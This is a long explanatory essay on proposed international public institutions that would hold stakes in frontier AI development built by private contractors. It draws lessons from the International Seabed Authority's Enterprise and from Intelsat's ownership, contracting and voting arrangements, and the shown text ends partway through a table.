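# International public institutions for frontier AI development with public stakes and private contractors

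## What is proposed, and the industry it would deal with

An international public institution for frontier AI development is a proposed organisation through which a group of states would own a stake in the development of the most capable AI systems, while private companies built them. The states would share control and returns without having to run an AI company. No such institution exists, so claims about how one would work are based on older international enterprises, theory and design documents.

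Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Which systems qualify changes quickly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the frontier models of a year earlier had become outdated and widely available. A developer trains such a system by running very large amounts of text, images and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called the model weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without its maker's help, so control of a model depends mostly on who holds the weights. Training compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step on two numbers. Engineers run these calculations on specialised processors called GPUs.

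### Owning, buying and regulating

The institution could have one or more of three powers. It could own data centres, model weights, patents or shares in a developer. It could buy from developers, paying them to train a model or to give member states access on agreed terms. It could also regulate, making rules that bind developers whether or not they sell to it.

Much depends on how an institution combines regulating, buying and owning shares. Suppose a developer finishes a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, and thirty states want it held back for three months while they repair their own systems. A body that can only regulate can order the delay if the state where the developer works has given such orders legal force, but it has no right to use the model for the repairs and earns nothing when the model later goes on sale. A body that can only buy gets what its contract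 provides, perhaps early access for its members' engineers, while the developer remains free to sell the model to everyone else immediately. A body that only owns a fifth of the shares can vote for a delay, but the other shareholders can outvote it.

With all three powers, the body can order the delay, use the model on its members' networks in the meantime, and collect its share of the income afterwards. Unlike an inspector without shares, it also has a reason to shorten the delay, because it loses money every week that the product stays off the market. Separate boards for inspecting and for holding shares would limit this conflict of interest but probably not remove it, since the same governments would control both.

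Bodies with one of the powers are easier to find than bodies with all of them. The European Commission is working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that would mainly own stakes in companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that the fund could invest in AI, semiconductors and space connectivity, and according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii* it could take shareholdings in such companies. The usual model for buying is Gavi, the international vaccine partnership, which doesn't need to own a drug company to negotiate bulk contracts with drug companies and promise in advance to purchase vaccines for poor countries.

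CERN, the European physics laboratory that several states run together, has come close to a contract of this sort for AI. In October 2026 it agreed with Mistral, a French developer, to build a model called Flare for reconstructing particle collisions. CERN has the collision data, and Mistral has experience building models. But CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* calls the agreement a statement of intent and reports no budget or timetable. Flare would also be trained on simulated collisions, which makes it much narrower than a general-purpose model.

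Two related ideas often share this one's names. A safety inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checks what developers do and has no stake in the result. A public laboratory hires its own scientists and builds things itself. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which is close to a public laboratory.

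EFAI has public owners and private money. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states are preparing a consortium under EU law to pool their computing capacity, and the consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit European company. The company will recruit the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. The work therefore stays inside the public body, and the private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German group Schwarz Digits, contribute to it rather than being paid by it, as contractors would be. It is unclear how far EFAI will work at the frontier. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* presents it as a joint lab for frontier models, whereas Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement,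 emphasises research too long-term for venture capital and work beyond large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots.

### The companies on the other side of the contract

An institution that wanted to contract for frontier AI in late 2026 would find few sellers. The three largest laboratories belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies. Meta also develops models, China has its own developers, and Mistral is widely seen as Europe's best chance of catching up with the United States and China.

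The companies' ownership differs in ways that matter for a public stake. Google's laboratory belongs to a listed parent company, so a government can readily buy shares, but those shares also cover search, advertising and cloud businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI, so a stake in either would be much more directly a stake in AI. Both were still preparing for the stock market in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI was weighing a listing, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con...* (2026). Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund ahead of its own listing, according to a headline carried by The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

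Until such companies list their shares, outsiders can only roughly estimate what they are worth. The valuation of an unlisted company is usually the share price in its latest funding round multiplied by its total number of shares, although only a few investors paid that price and they may have received special rights with it. Revenue figures in the press are usually unaudited annualised rates, which scale up a recent month or quarter to a full year and come from the company or anonymous sources. A treaty that used such numbers to set the price of a public stake would be relying on guesswork, and errors could be expensive. If a developer were worth $1 trillion (an illustration, not an estimate), a 10% stake would cost $100 billion.

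Planned spending gives a better sense of scale. Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure programme, aims for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, with a planned investment of $500 billion, according to Infobae. EFAI's founders announced resources of more than €1 billion for its first phase, including an initial €800 million from private partners over five years. Some of that will come as computing time and engineering help, and the announcement does not break it down by company. Stargate's planned investment is several hundred times larger than EFAI's announced resources.

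The computing power can also be compared, very roughly. The seven European states plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for a data-centre chip during training, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, shared among all the laboratory's projects. Ten gigawatts would run some 5 million processors, assuming 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overheads. The ratio is again in the hundreds. Better chips on one side or the other would change it, but not by enough for a public body with a budget like EFAI's to rival the frontier companies, though it could be their customer.

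States built the first nuclear weapons and reactors, among the technologies people most often compare with AI, in their own programmes. They held the materials and the secrets, and decided afterwards what private firms could do. In AI, companies came first and already have the weights, data centres, customers and staff, so a group of states would have to pay for a share of these or compel the owners to give it up.

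The companies also know far more about their own systems than any buyer would. Ho and colleagues expected that even a large international project limited to safety research would have trouble getting access to the companies' models, because access can let outsiders copy a model's weights or work out how to reproduce it, and a developer's business depends on preventing both. An institution that wanted to own the weights would be asking for much more than access.

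States have leverage over the industry because advanced chips and large data centres come from a small number of countries. But a coalition without those countries cannot use that leverage.

### From a paper of 2023 to the politics of 2026

In AI policy, the idea goes back to the "Frontier AI Collaborative", one of four institutions that Ho and colleagues sketched in 2023. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the proposal came partly from inside the companies it would affect. The Collaborative would be an international partnership of public and private bodies. Because frontier systems are so expensive to develop, it would draw on what industry already has, "contracting access to or funding innovation in" suitable technology from the developers. In the terms used above, it would mostly buy, and the paper does not propose that it hold shares in the developers or set out any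 voting rules.

Ho and colleagues proposed such an institution for two purposes. The first was to bring AI to societies that companies serve badly because of poor language coverage, high prices or restricted access. The second, which they called more speculative, was political. A technologically strong, neutral coalition might make it less dangerous for a state to fall behind in an AI race, and states might accept stricter rules in return for access to the coalition's models.

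They saw a difficulty with each purpose. Poor countries often lack the infrastructure, training and local businesses to make use of AI, so access alone may do little for them, and the money might achieve more in other development programmes. The political purpose is difficult because a model strong enough to defend against dangerous AI is probably dangerous itself, and the more widely a coalition shares control of it, the more chances there are for it to leak. They proposed restricting the movement of model weights and, where necessary, refusing membership to states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only states that had joined a wider regime of rules. Sharing the technology conflicts with containing it, and there is no clean solution, so anyone who later proposes a design to do both should have to explain how it handles the conflict.

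The same paper distinguished the Collaborative from two other bodies. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and an AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together on the model of CERN. These correspond closely to the inspectorate and the public laboratory. The paper allowed that one institution might do the work of several.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) is a literature review that covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models by function, such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, running joint research and distributing benefits. A body that owned, bought and regulated would fit several of these models, and the review does not classify institutions by who holds their shares. It leaves open whether such hybrids are needed, whether members should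 decide by consensus or simple majority, and how an institution's mandate should change as the technology does. Almost everyone working on these questions has to reason from old precedents, and Maas and Villalobos also warn that proposals modelled on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how far states have since moved towards extending existing bodies and signing non-binding agreements. The more concrete designs of 2025 and 2026 begin to specify shareholdings and voting rules.

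No government or company is known to have formally proposed a body with all three powers by early December 2026. That judgement rests on news coverage from the autumn, which could easily miss a confidential or little-noticed plan. The nearest thing to an endorsement is a second-hand account in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which reported in October that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described to his staff three ways the race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might end. One of them, the "Demis plan", is named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Under this plan, according to The News International's summary, the main laboratories would merge, or channel their research through a single international consortium that supplied frontier models to the participating nations.

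That matches the idea, at least in outline, though the published accounts don't make clear who would own the consortium. The evidence is also thin. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) notes that the story came from two people familiar with the meeting and that no official OpenAI strategy document supports it. Altman reportedly preferred an inspectorate like the IAEA, which he and two colleagues had already called for in 2023. He said OpenAI would decide within a year which path to support formally.

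The proposals from governments and companies are for oversight. On 21 September 2026 the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released a statement that 20 countries and the European Union had endorsed. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column in the Indian Express, reports that the statement asks members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution and developers to admit independent evaluators. The column mentions no public ownership. The United States, China and India did not sign. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a self-regulatory body modelled on the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. They plan to launch it around the turn of the year and still disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to third parties. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would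 shield the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors.

The American position matters most, because the three largest laboratories are American. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of the biggest companies signed an accord on self-policing. Görgen (2026), a critic of the accord, notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and creates no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Having left these companies to police themselves, the American government seems unlikely to let an international body regulate them soon. A large foreign shareholding would probably need its approval as well. A contract to buy access needs a willing seller and no American export restriction, so buying is the power that a group of states could most plausibly exercise first.

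## The seabed Enterprise: a public mining body alongside private contractors

In deep-sea mining, governments have already given one international body both the power to regulate an industry and its own company in that industry. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to control mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. The convention also created the Enterprise, an arm of the Authority that was to mine for the benefit of all states while private and state-owned companies mined nearby.

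Nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially, and the Enterprise has never had a mine or the money to open one, so the regime can't show whether a public body would do well alongside private contractors. It is better evidence of how states bargain over such a body. States wrote terms for a public mining company in 1982, most of the countries with the mining technology refused them, and in 1994 the two sides agreed on different terms.

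### Common heritage and the parallel system

The treaty text reprinted in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) makes the deep seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim any part of the seabed or its minerals, and no company may acquire any. All rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority acts. A miner gets title to minerals only by bringing them up under the Authority's rules. Mining must benefit everyone, with particular regard to developing countries, but the treaty left the Authority to work out how to share the money.

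The minerals that attracted the most interest were polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps on the seabed that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. By 1982 companies had spent money looking for them, but nobody owned a deposit, so a company that wanted secure rights had a reason to accept the Authority's conditions. AI developers already own their models, so they don't have this reason to accept conditions from an international institution.

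Every party to the Convention has a seat in the Authority's Assembly. A 36-member Council makes most of the decisions that matter to miners, with advice from an expert Legal and Technical Commission. The Authority can inspect installations and fine contractors, and it can end a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations.

A company can apply to the Authority only if its state of nationality sponsors it. If another state or that state's nationals control the company, that state must sponsor it too. A sponsor must use its own legal system to make the contractor comply. It isn't liable for damage the contractor causes if it has passed reasonably appropriate laws and taken administrative steps to enforce them. The Authority relies on sponsors because it has no police and no power to seize a company's bank account. An AI institution would similarly depend on the host country, the state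 whose law and police power reach the developer.

Many developing countries wanted the Authority to do all the mining, while industrial countries wanted it to license companies. The Convention provided for both, in what negotiators called the parallel system. The Enterprise would mine directly, and sponsored contractors would mine under contracts with the Authority.

On paper, the Enterprise was a fairly ordinary company. Its 15 board members, elected by the Assembly, would have one vote each and could take no instructions from governments. It had to follow commercial principles, though the Council could give it directives. It could borrow, own property and sue, and membership alone would not make states liable for its debts. From the beginning, the treaty allowed this public owner to use private builders, either by buying equipment and services by tender, based on the best combination of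 quality, price and delivery time, or by forming joint ventures with contractors. The Enterprise would own the minerals it produced and sell them without special discounts. It would transfer its income to the Authority, except for what the Assembly let it keep as reserves.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a company from an industrial country wants to explore for nodules. It finds a sponsor and surveys an area large and rich enough for two mining operations. The area need not be continuous. The company then divides it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and sends the Authority the coordinates and all its data on both parts, including maps, samples, and the nodules' abundance and metal content.

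The Authority has 45 days to choose the part it will reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. It can take another 45 days if it asks an independent expert whether the company has submitted all the required data. Meanwhile, the Legal and Technical Commission reviews the company's plan of work. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. If the Council reaches no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan is automatically approved.

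The chosen part becomes a reserved area once the Council approves the plan for the other part and the company signs its contract. The company gets 15 years of exclusive exploration rights, which the Authority can extend by up to five years at a time. The company needs further approval before it can mine.

People who share a cake sometimes use the same method, in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Suppose the whole site is worth $2 billion. If the company divides it into parts worth $1.4 billion and $600 million, the Authority will take the richer part and leave the company with $600 million. An equal division guarantees the company $1 billion, the most it can be sure of getting. The company therefore has a selfish reason to divide the site fairly, and the Authority only has to judge which part is better, without calculating what the site is worth.

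Even that requires good information. A company that knew where the best nodules were could leave out some results to make the poorer part look slightly richer, so that the Authority chose it. The duty to submit all the data and the option of calling in an expert are meant to prevent this, but an expert will notice a gap in a file more easily than a sample the company never recorded.

The Authority also gets a surveyed mine site without having paid for the survey. A 1982 resolution on early investors gives some idea of the cost. To register, a company or state had to have spent at least $30 million on preparatory work, at least a tenth of it on locating, surveying and evaluating its site. The contractor in effect hands over the second site as an entry fee in kind, years before it earns anything. An AI developer could divide data-centre capacity in this way, but it couldn't usefully split a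 trained model.

The Enterprise has the first right to use a reserved area. If a developing country, or a company it sponsors and controls, wants the site, the Enterprise must decide whether to use it. The Enterprise has never mined, so others have applied for reserved areas. The International Seabed Authority (2022) recorded that Tonga Offshore Mining Limited applied in 2008 to explore 74,713 square kilometres of reserved seabed. The Authority later gave a contract to the applicant, which was a subsidiary of the Canadian company Nautilus Minerals.

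Jaeckel, Ardron and Gjerde point out in *Sharing benefits of the common heritage of mankind* that the regime does not define a developing country, and that Singapore and China have obtained exploration contracts in reserved areas. These contracts don't necessarily breach the rules, but they fit poorly with what the phrase "developing country" suggests. The reservation kept sites out of the original applicants' hands but was less effective at directing them to the countries least able to find a site themselves.

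### What the industrial countries changed in 1994

By late 1993 enough states, nearly all of them developing countries, had ratified the Convention to bring it into force a year later. A history by the International Seabed Authority (2022) attributes the rejection of the Convention mainly to unresolved philosophical and ideological disputes over the mining regime.

Van Dyke and Yuen's *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom of the High Seas"* (1982) described the Reagan administration's ongoing reappraisal of the American position. The administration then refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention. It objected to production limits, compulsory technology transfer, and a decision-making system in which other states could outvote the countries paying for the regime. It also objected to a review conference that could change the rules for the United States without American consent.

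Four years of consultations at the United Nations led to a second treaty, the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. Its preamble refers to "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches" and to the wish for universal participation, which the General Assembly also gave as its aim when it adopted the text. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and state enterprises had lost favor. Commercial mining also looked much further off than it had in 1982, so developing countries were giving up something less immediate.

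The new treaty formally only implements the old one, but it prevails where the two conflict. To enter into force, it needed the consent of 40 states, including at least seven from the group linked to the early seabed investments, of which at least five had to be developed countries.

**Funding.** The 1982 text promised the Enterprise enough money to explore and exploit one mine site and to transport, process and market the metals. All parties would lend half of the money without interest and guarantee commercial loans for the other half, each in proportion to its share of the United Nations budget. The United States then paid 25% of that budget. If it had joined and the first mine had cost, say, $1 billion, it would have lent $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million to finance a competitor of its own companies. The 1994 agreement removed the obligation for states to finance the Enterprise's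 mines, including those of its joint ventures.

The 1982 convention let the Enterprise mine alone or with a partner, but the 1994 agreement requires it to begin with joint ventures. Until the Enterprise operates independently, the Authority's Secretariat performs its functions, mostly following metal markets, evaluating data on reserved areas and studying possible joint ventures. The Council must consider making the Enterprise independent when it approves another miner's plan for commercial mining or receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise. It issues a directive granting independence only if joint-venture operations would accord with "sound commercial principles".

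**Technology.** Under the 1982 text, every contractor had to promise to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise on fair and reasonable commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't get equally good technology on the open market. The promise covered manuals, designs, training and technical advice as well as equipment. A contractor could use a supplier's technology that was not generally available only if the supplier gave written assurance that the Enterprise could have it too. These duties would have lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

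Under the 1994 agreement, the Enterprise is to get technology on the open market or through a joint venture. If it can't, the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsors for help, on commercial terms and with effective protection of intellectual property. This part of the agreement is the most directly relevant to AI, because a clause that required developers to supply their model weights would look much more like the abandoned technology clause than like a reserved area. The objecting states did not accept compulsory transfer even at a commercial price. However, they objected to several rules together, so it's impossible to know whether this one alone would have kept them out.

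To protect countries that mined nickel on land, the 1982 text capped nickel production from the seabed for up to 25 years. The ceiling for a given year was the growth in world consumption over the five years before seabed production began, plus 60% of the growth since then, both measured on a long-term trend line. Suppose consumption on that line was 1 million tonnes five years before production began, 1.16 million when it began, and 1.56 million ten years later. The ceiling in that last year would be 160,000 tonnes plus 240,000 (60% of 400,000), or 400,000 tonnes. The text also reserved a quota of 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise and limited any single plan of work to 46,500 tonnes a year.

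The 1994 agreement replaced the production ceiling and the Enterprise's quota with trade rules that bar most subsidies and any discrimination between seabed minerals and minerals from elsewhere.

**Unused reserved areas.** A contractor now has the right of first refusal on any joint venture with the Enterprise in the area it gave up. If the Enterprise submits no plan for the area within 15 years, the contractor may apply for it, provided it offers in good faith to include the Enterprise as a partner. The 15 years run from when the area is reserved or when the Enterprise becomes independent, whichever is later. Because the Enterprise isn't independent, the 15 years have not begun, and contractors can't yet apply. If it does become independent, it could eventually lose unused areas to the companies that surveyed them.

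**Votes.** The new rules divide the Council into voting groups called chambers. Large consumers or importers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters of the metals each form a chamber with four seats. The developing countries on the Council form another. A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three of the four investor countries can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. The agreement also offers a consumer seat to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force, which was the United States. It dropped the review conference and left changes to the ordinary amendment procedure.

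The agreement brought most industrial countries into the Convention, which now has 169 states and the European Union as parties. The United States has never joined, although a seat is reserved for it, and has kept its own law for licensing deep-sea miners. Jaeckel and colleagues judge that the changes secured almost universal support but weakened the rules for sharing benefits, and that the loss of guaranteed funding makes an independent Enterprise doubtful.

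### A share in the mine instead of half the site

Nodule sites are the easiest to divide into equal parts because nodules lie on the surface of the seabed. The Authority later wrote exploration rules for polymetallic sulphides, which form around hot springs on the seabed, and for cobalt-rich crusts, which grow on undersea mountains. According to Jaeckel and colleagues, these deposits extend in three dimensions, and a company might have to drill before it could identify two sites of equal value. The International Seabed Authority's *Current status of reserved areas with ISA* (2024) gives the same reason for using a different system.

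Under the International Seabed Authority's *2010 Regulations on Prospecting and Exploration for Polymetallic Sulphides in the Area* (2010), an applicant can either contribute a reserved area, as under the earlier system, or offer the Enterprise a share of ownership (equity) in a joint venture. The crust regulations offer the same choice. An applicant that takes the equity option keeps its whole site and doesn't have to survey a second one.

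The Enterprise then receives at least 20% of the joint venture. It pays nothing, directly or indirectly, for half of that stake, which carries the same rights as the applicant's own shares, including a share of profit from the first distribution. The other half carries the same rights, except that it earns no profit until the applicant has recovered its whole equity investment in the venture. The applicant must also offer to sell the Enterprise up to another 30%, on equal terms with its own shares.

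The Enterprise doesn't have to lend to the venture, guarantee its debts or put in more capital to maintain its percentage stake. The natural reading is that its stake doesn't shrink when the contractor invests more, although the clause could be clearer.

Suppose a contractor puts $900 million into a mine that distributes $200 million of profit every year for 20 years, and the Enterprise takes the minimum stake and buys no more shares. The regulations don't specify who receives the profit withheld from the deferred shares, so this example assumes the contractor does. The contractor then collects $180 million a year and recovers its $900 million after five years.

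| Recipient | Each year, years 1–5 | Each year, years 6–20 | Total over 20 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enterprise, free-carried 10% | $20 million | $20 million | $400 million |
| Enterprise, deferred 10% | $0 | $20 million | $300 million |
| Contractor, 80% | $180 million | $160 million | $3.3 billion |

The Enterprise's nominal 20% thus brings in 17.5% of the distributed profit. Because much of the money comes late, the share is worth even less at the outset, about 15.5% of the total if future payments are discounted by 10% a year. This is still a good return, since the Enterprise invests nothing and would lose nothing if the mine failed.

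The Enterprise would have to pay for the additional 30%, however. If the price were proportional to the capital invested, it would need $270 million, and no state has a duty to provide any of it. A footnote in the regulations leaves the terms of purchase to be decided later.

A public body with a share of profit also earns nothing until there is a profit. Jaeckel and colleagues compare such stakes with royalties, which a miner pays on what it extracts whether or not it makes money. Under a joint venture alone, mining could damage the seabed for years while earning the public nothing. An AI institution with shares in a developer would face this problem sooner than a mining body, because AI companies can spend everything they earn on the next model for a long time. The order of payment would then matter more than the size of the stake. An institution that was paid only after the developer had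 recovered its whole investment might wait indefinitely if that investment kept growing.

By 2016, nine of the ten contractors exploring for sulphides or crusts had chosen to offer equity rather than a reserved area. Their choice is understandable because a reserved area requires survey work immediately, whereas the equity stake takes effect only when they sign a contract for commercial mining. In 2013, the Authority's Council had already asked the Legal and Technical Commission to review the equity option, with a view to aligning the rules for all three kinds of mineral, according to a decision of the International Seabed Authority.

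The comparison is less clear for the public side. Jaeckel and colleagues note that a reserved area lets a particular developing country take part in mining and learn how to do it, while equity spreads money more widely through the Enterprise but gives no one direct experience. This is a strong objection if the aim is participation, but if the aim is income, a free tenth of the profits may well be worth more than a site the Enterprise can't afford to mine.

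### Two offers, and the Enterprise in 2026

The Enterprise has had two serious offers of a joint venture. In 2012 Nautilus Minerals, whose Tongan subsidiary already held a contract in reserved areas, proposed working with the Enterprise to develop more reserved blocks in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a large nodule field in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. The Council considered the offer in 2013 and concluded that it was too early for the Enterprise to operate independently. The Authority had no rules for commercial mining, and the Enterprise had no money or staff of its own to assess the deal. Nautilus became insolvent in 2019.

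In 2018 Poland's government asked to negotiate a joint venture with the Enterprise, which would have had a state rather than a company as its partner. The Authority's Secretary-General appointed a special representative to act for the Enterprise, but no joint venture followed. There were still no rules under which the partners could have mined.

The 1994 agreement made such failures likely. The Enterprise can become independent only after the Council finds that joint ventures with it make commercial sense. Until then, it has no independent management to negotiate a venture that would persuade the Council, and must rely on a Secretariat that also administers the contracts of its possible partners and competitors. The drafters reasonably wanted to avoid paying for an idle company when mining was decades away, but they did not provide even a small budget for evaluating and negotiating offers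 before the Enterprise became independent. An AI institution would have the same problem if it waited for a developer's offer before hiring people who could evaluate it.

Governments began negotiating over the Enterprise in 1969, according to a background paper by the International Seabed Authority (2022). In January 2026 it still had an interim Director-General and was not yet operating independently. The work under way was legal drafting. The Authority was still writing its long-delayed rules for commercial mining, and it was unclear when the word "contractor" in the draft should include the Enterprise.

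In *Treatment of the Enterprise in the Draft ISA Exploitation Regulations* (2026), the Interim Director-General of the Enterprise and the United Kingdom jointly reviewed the draft. A 1994 rule puts the Enterprise under the same obligations as other contractors, so they concluded that it should count as a contractor by default, with the same environmental and safety duties and penalties.

Exceptions are necessary because the Enterprise is an unusual company. It has no parent company to answer for its debts and no owners who could sell it. It is meant to receive training and technology, whereas other contractors provide them. It has some immunity from national courts, and it is exempt from royalties until it can support itself, for up to ten years.

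The paper compares two ways of handling the exceptions. The rules could list each one expressly, which would mean changing at least 39 regulations, 4 annexes and 4 other definitions. Or they could exclude the Enterprise wherever the context and the "spirit" of the treaties required it, leaving readers to interpret more than 800 uses of the word. The paper leans towards the express list because miners and governments need to know in advance which rules apply. This preference is sensible, though the number of changes shows how much drafting "the same rules for everyone" can require when one of the competitors belongs to the regulator.

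The exception for sponsorship leaves the hardest gap to fill. The Enterprise has no nationality and therefore no sponsoring state, so no national law makes it comply with the mining rules. The paper suggests that the Authority could take over some of a sponsor's functions, such as receiving notices, if the regulations allowed it. The Authority would then supervise its own mining company in place of a state, while also approving its plans and collecting its royalties.

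## Intelsat: a system owned by many states and built by private firms

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, had the money, customers and working equipment that the Enterprise lacked. From 1964 its members jointly owned satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents, while private manufacturers, mostly American, built the satellites under contract. The first satellite reached orbit in April 1965, less than eight months after the founding agreements, and by 1969 the system covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. Joint ownership and private construction can therefore produce a working system, though it is less clear how much of Intelsat's success depended on conditions that AI doesn't share.

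### COMSAT, a private company with a public task

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how the United States committed itself to an international satellite system before consulting any other country. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, but the Americans were ahead in communications satellites and wanted a quick victory and to reach developing countries before the Soviets did. The likely alternative to an international system was a private one owned by AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States and would mostly have served the profitable route to Europe.

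American officials disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department preferred a private company, which it expected to be faster, while the State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership. The Senate was divided too. According to an interview in the COMSAT History Project, opponents who filibustered the bill doubted, among other things, that it protected American foreign policy.

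The compromise was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, which Congress authorised in 1962. COMSAT (1978) described itself as a privately owned corporation with a legal mandate to establish a global system together with other countries. Communications companies such as AT&T were to hold half its shares and the general public the other half. Six of its 15 directors represented the communications companies, six represented the public shareholders and the President appointed the other three. These three could raise objections but could not outvote the other twelve, so the government influenced the company mainly through the founding law and the agencies that supervised it.

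Each government that joined Intelsat signed a treaty with the others, then either signed a second, commercial agreement itself or named a body to sign it. Britain's signatory was its Postmaster General, West Germany's was its state post office, and Japan's was a telephone company. The American signatory and Intelsat's largest owner was COMSAT, a private company that had raised $200 million by selling shares in June 1964.

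### How the money and the contracts worked

Each member paid a fixed percentage of the cost of the satellites, called its quota, and owned the same percentage of them. The two founding agreements, reprinted in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave an estimated total cost of $200 million. Britain's quota of 8.4% came to $16.8 million and the Vatican's 0.05% to $100,000. If the system needed more money, no member had to contribute, but those that did would gain a larger share.

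Members also paid for the capacity they used. The charges covered running costs, the gradual repayment of capital and a return on it. The part for capital went back to the members in proportion to their shares of the investment. Suppose charges for a year came to $50 million, of which $30 million was for capital. A member with 2% of the investment and 4% of the use would pay $2 million and get back $600,000. A member with 4% of the investment and 2% of the use would pay $1 million and get back $1.2 million. Members whose share of the use exceeded their share of the investment would therefore want lower charges, and members in the opposite position would want higher ones.

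The permanent agreement of 1971 removed much of this conflict by matching each member's share of the investment to its share of the use. One proposal in the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) was to adjust the shares every year and keep the charge to correct for any gap that arose between adjustments.

COMSAT managed the system and hired the manufacturers. Joseph Pelton, who worked for COMSAT in the 1960s and later for Intelsat itself, emphasises in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (2025) that COMSAT bought satellites at fixed prices. Under a fixed price, the manufacturer bears the loss if the work costs more than it expected. The American military usually paid its contractors' costs plus a fee, which gave them little reason to economise.

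Fixed prices suited this technology because engineers had already shown that it worked. NASA had paid Hughes Aircraft about $4 million for three experimental satellites, and in 1963 the second worked in an orbit that kept pace with the Earth's rotation. COMSAT then ordered an improved version from Hughes, which became Intelsat's first satellite. By Pelton's figures, it could carry 240 telephone calls at once, compared with about 70 on the transatlantic cables of the time. A company would take a bigger risk by promising a fixed price for an AI model with abilities that no model yet had.

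Members and companies in their countries could use, without paying royalties, inventions and technical data that came directly out of Intelsat's contracts, but only to make equipment for Intelsat. For example, a French company could use a Hughes invention to compete for the next Intelsat order, but these terms gave it no right to use the invention in a rival system. If a contractor incorporated technology it already owned into the work, Intelsat's governing committee was to try to secure members' use of it on fair and reasonable terms, as far as they needed it to use the new inventions. None of these terms covered rockets.

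These rules were milder than the technology clause that industrial countries rejected for the seabed. Intelsat had paid for the new inventions, whereas the seabed clause covered technology that mining companies had developed at their own expense. An AI model built under a public contract would be hard to place in either category, because it would probably depend on years of earlier private work.

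**Contract awards.** Members hoped that investing would bring work to their own industries. The 1964 treaty required Intelsat to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to distribute contracts roughly according to investment quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. Companies from a country with 6% of the investment therefore had to match the best bid before that country's quota counted, and few could match the American manufacturers.

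By 1969 the distribution of Intelsat's contracts had caused resentment. The *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) record that some members' industries were winning important contracts while most members received none. Intelsat was encouraging international consortia and subcontracts to spread the work, which raised costs slightly. Members without an aerospace industry objected to paying extra so that other countries' companies could get a share. The permanent agreement dropped the earlier reference to quotas. It required open international tenders and, where bids were equally good, required Intelsat to award the contract in a way that would stimulate worldwide competition.

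### Who could block what under the 1964 agreement

The Interim Communications Satellite Committee governed Intelsat. Each member had votes equal to its quota, and small members had to combine their quotas to get a seat. The quotas reflected expected use, estimated from telephone traffic. This favoured the United States, especially because the estimate included long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii.

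MacAskill and Hadshar give the American share as 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but the annex to the agreement lists 61.0%. The difference affects whether the United States was guaranteed a majority, because new members could take up to 17% of the votes, reducing the founders' shares in proportion. At that limit, a share of 60.1% would have fallen to 49.9%, while a share of 61.0% would have fallen to 50.6%.

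| Votes held by | In 1964 | If new members took the full 17% |
|---|---:|---:|
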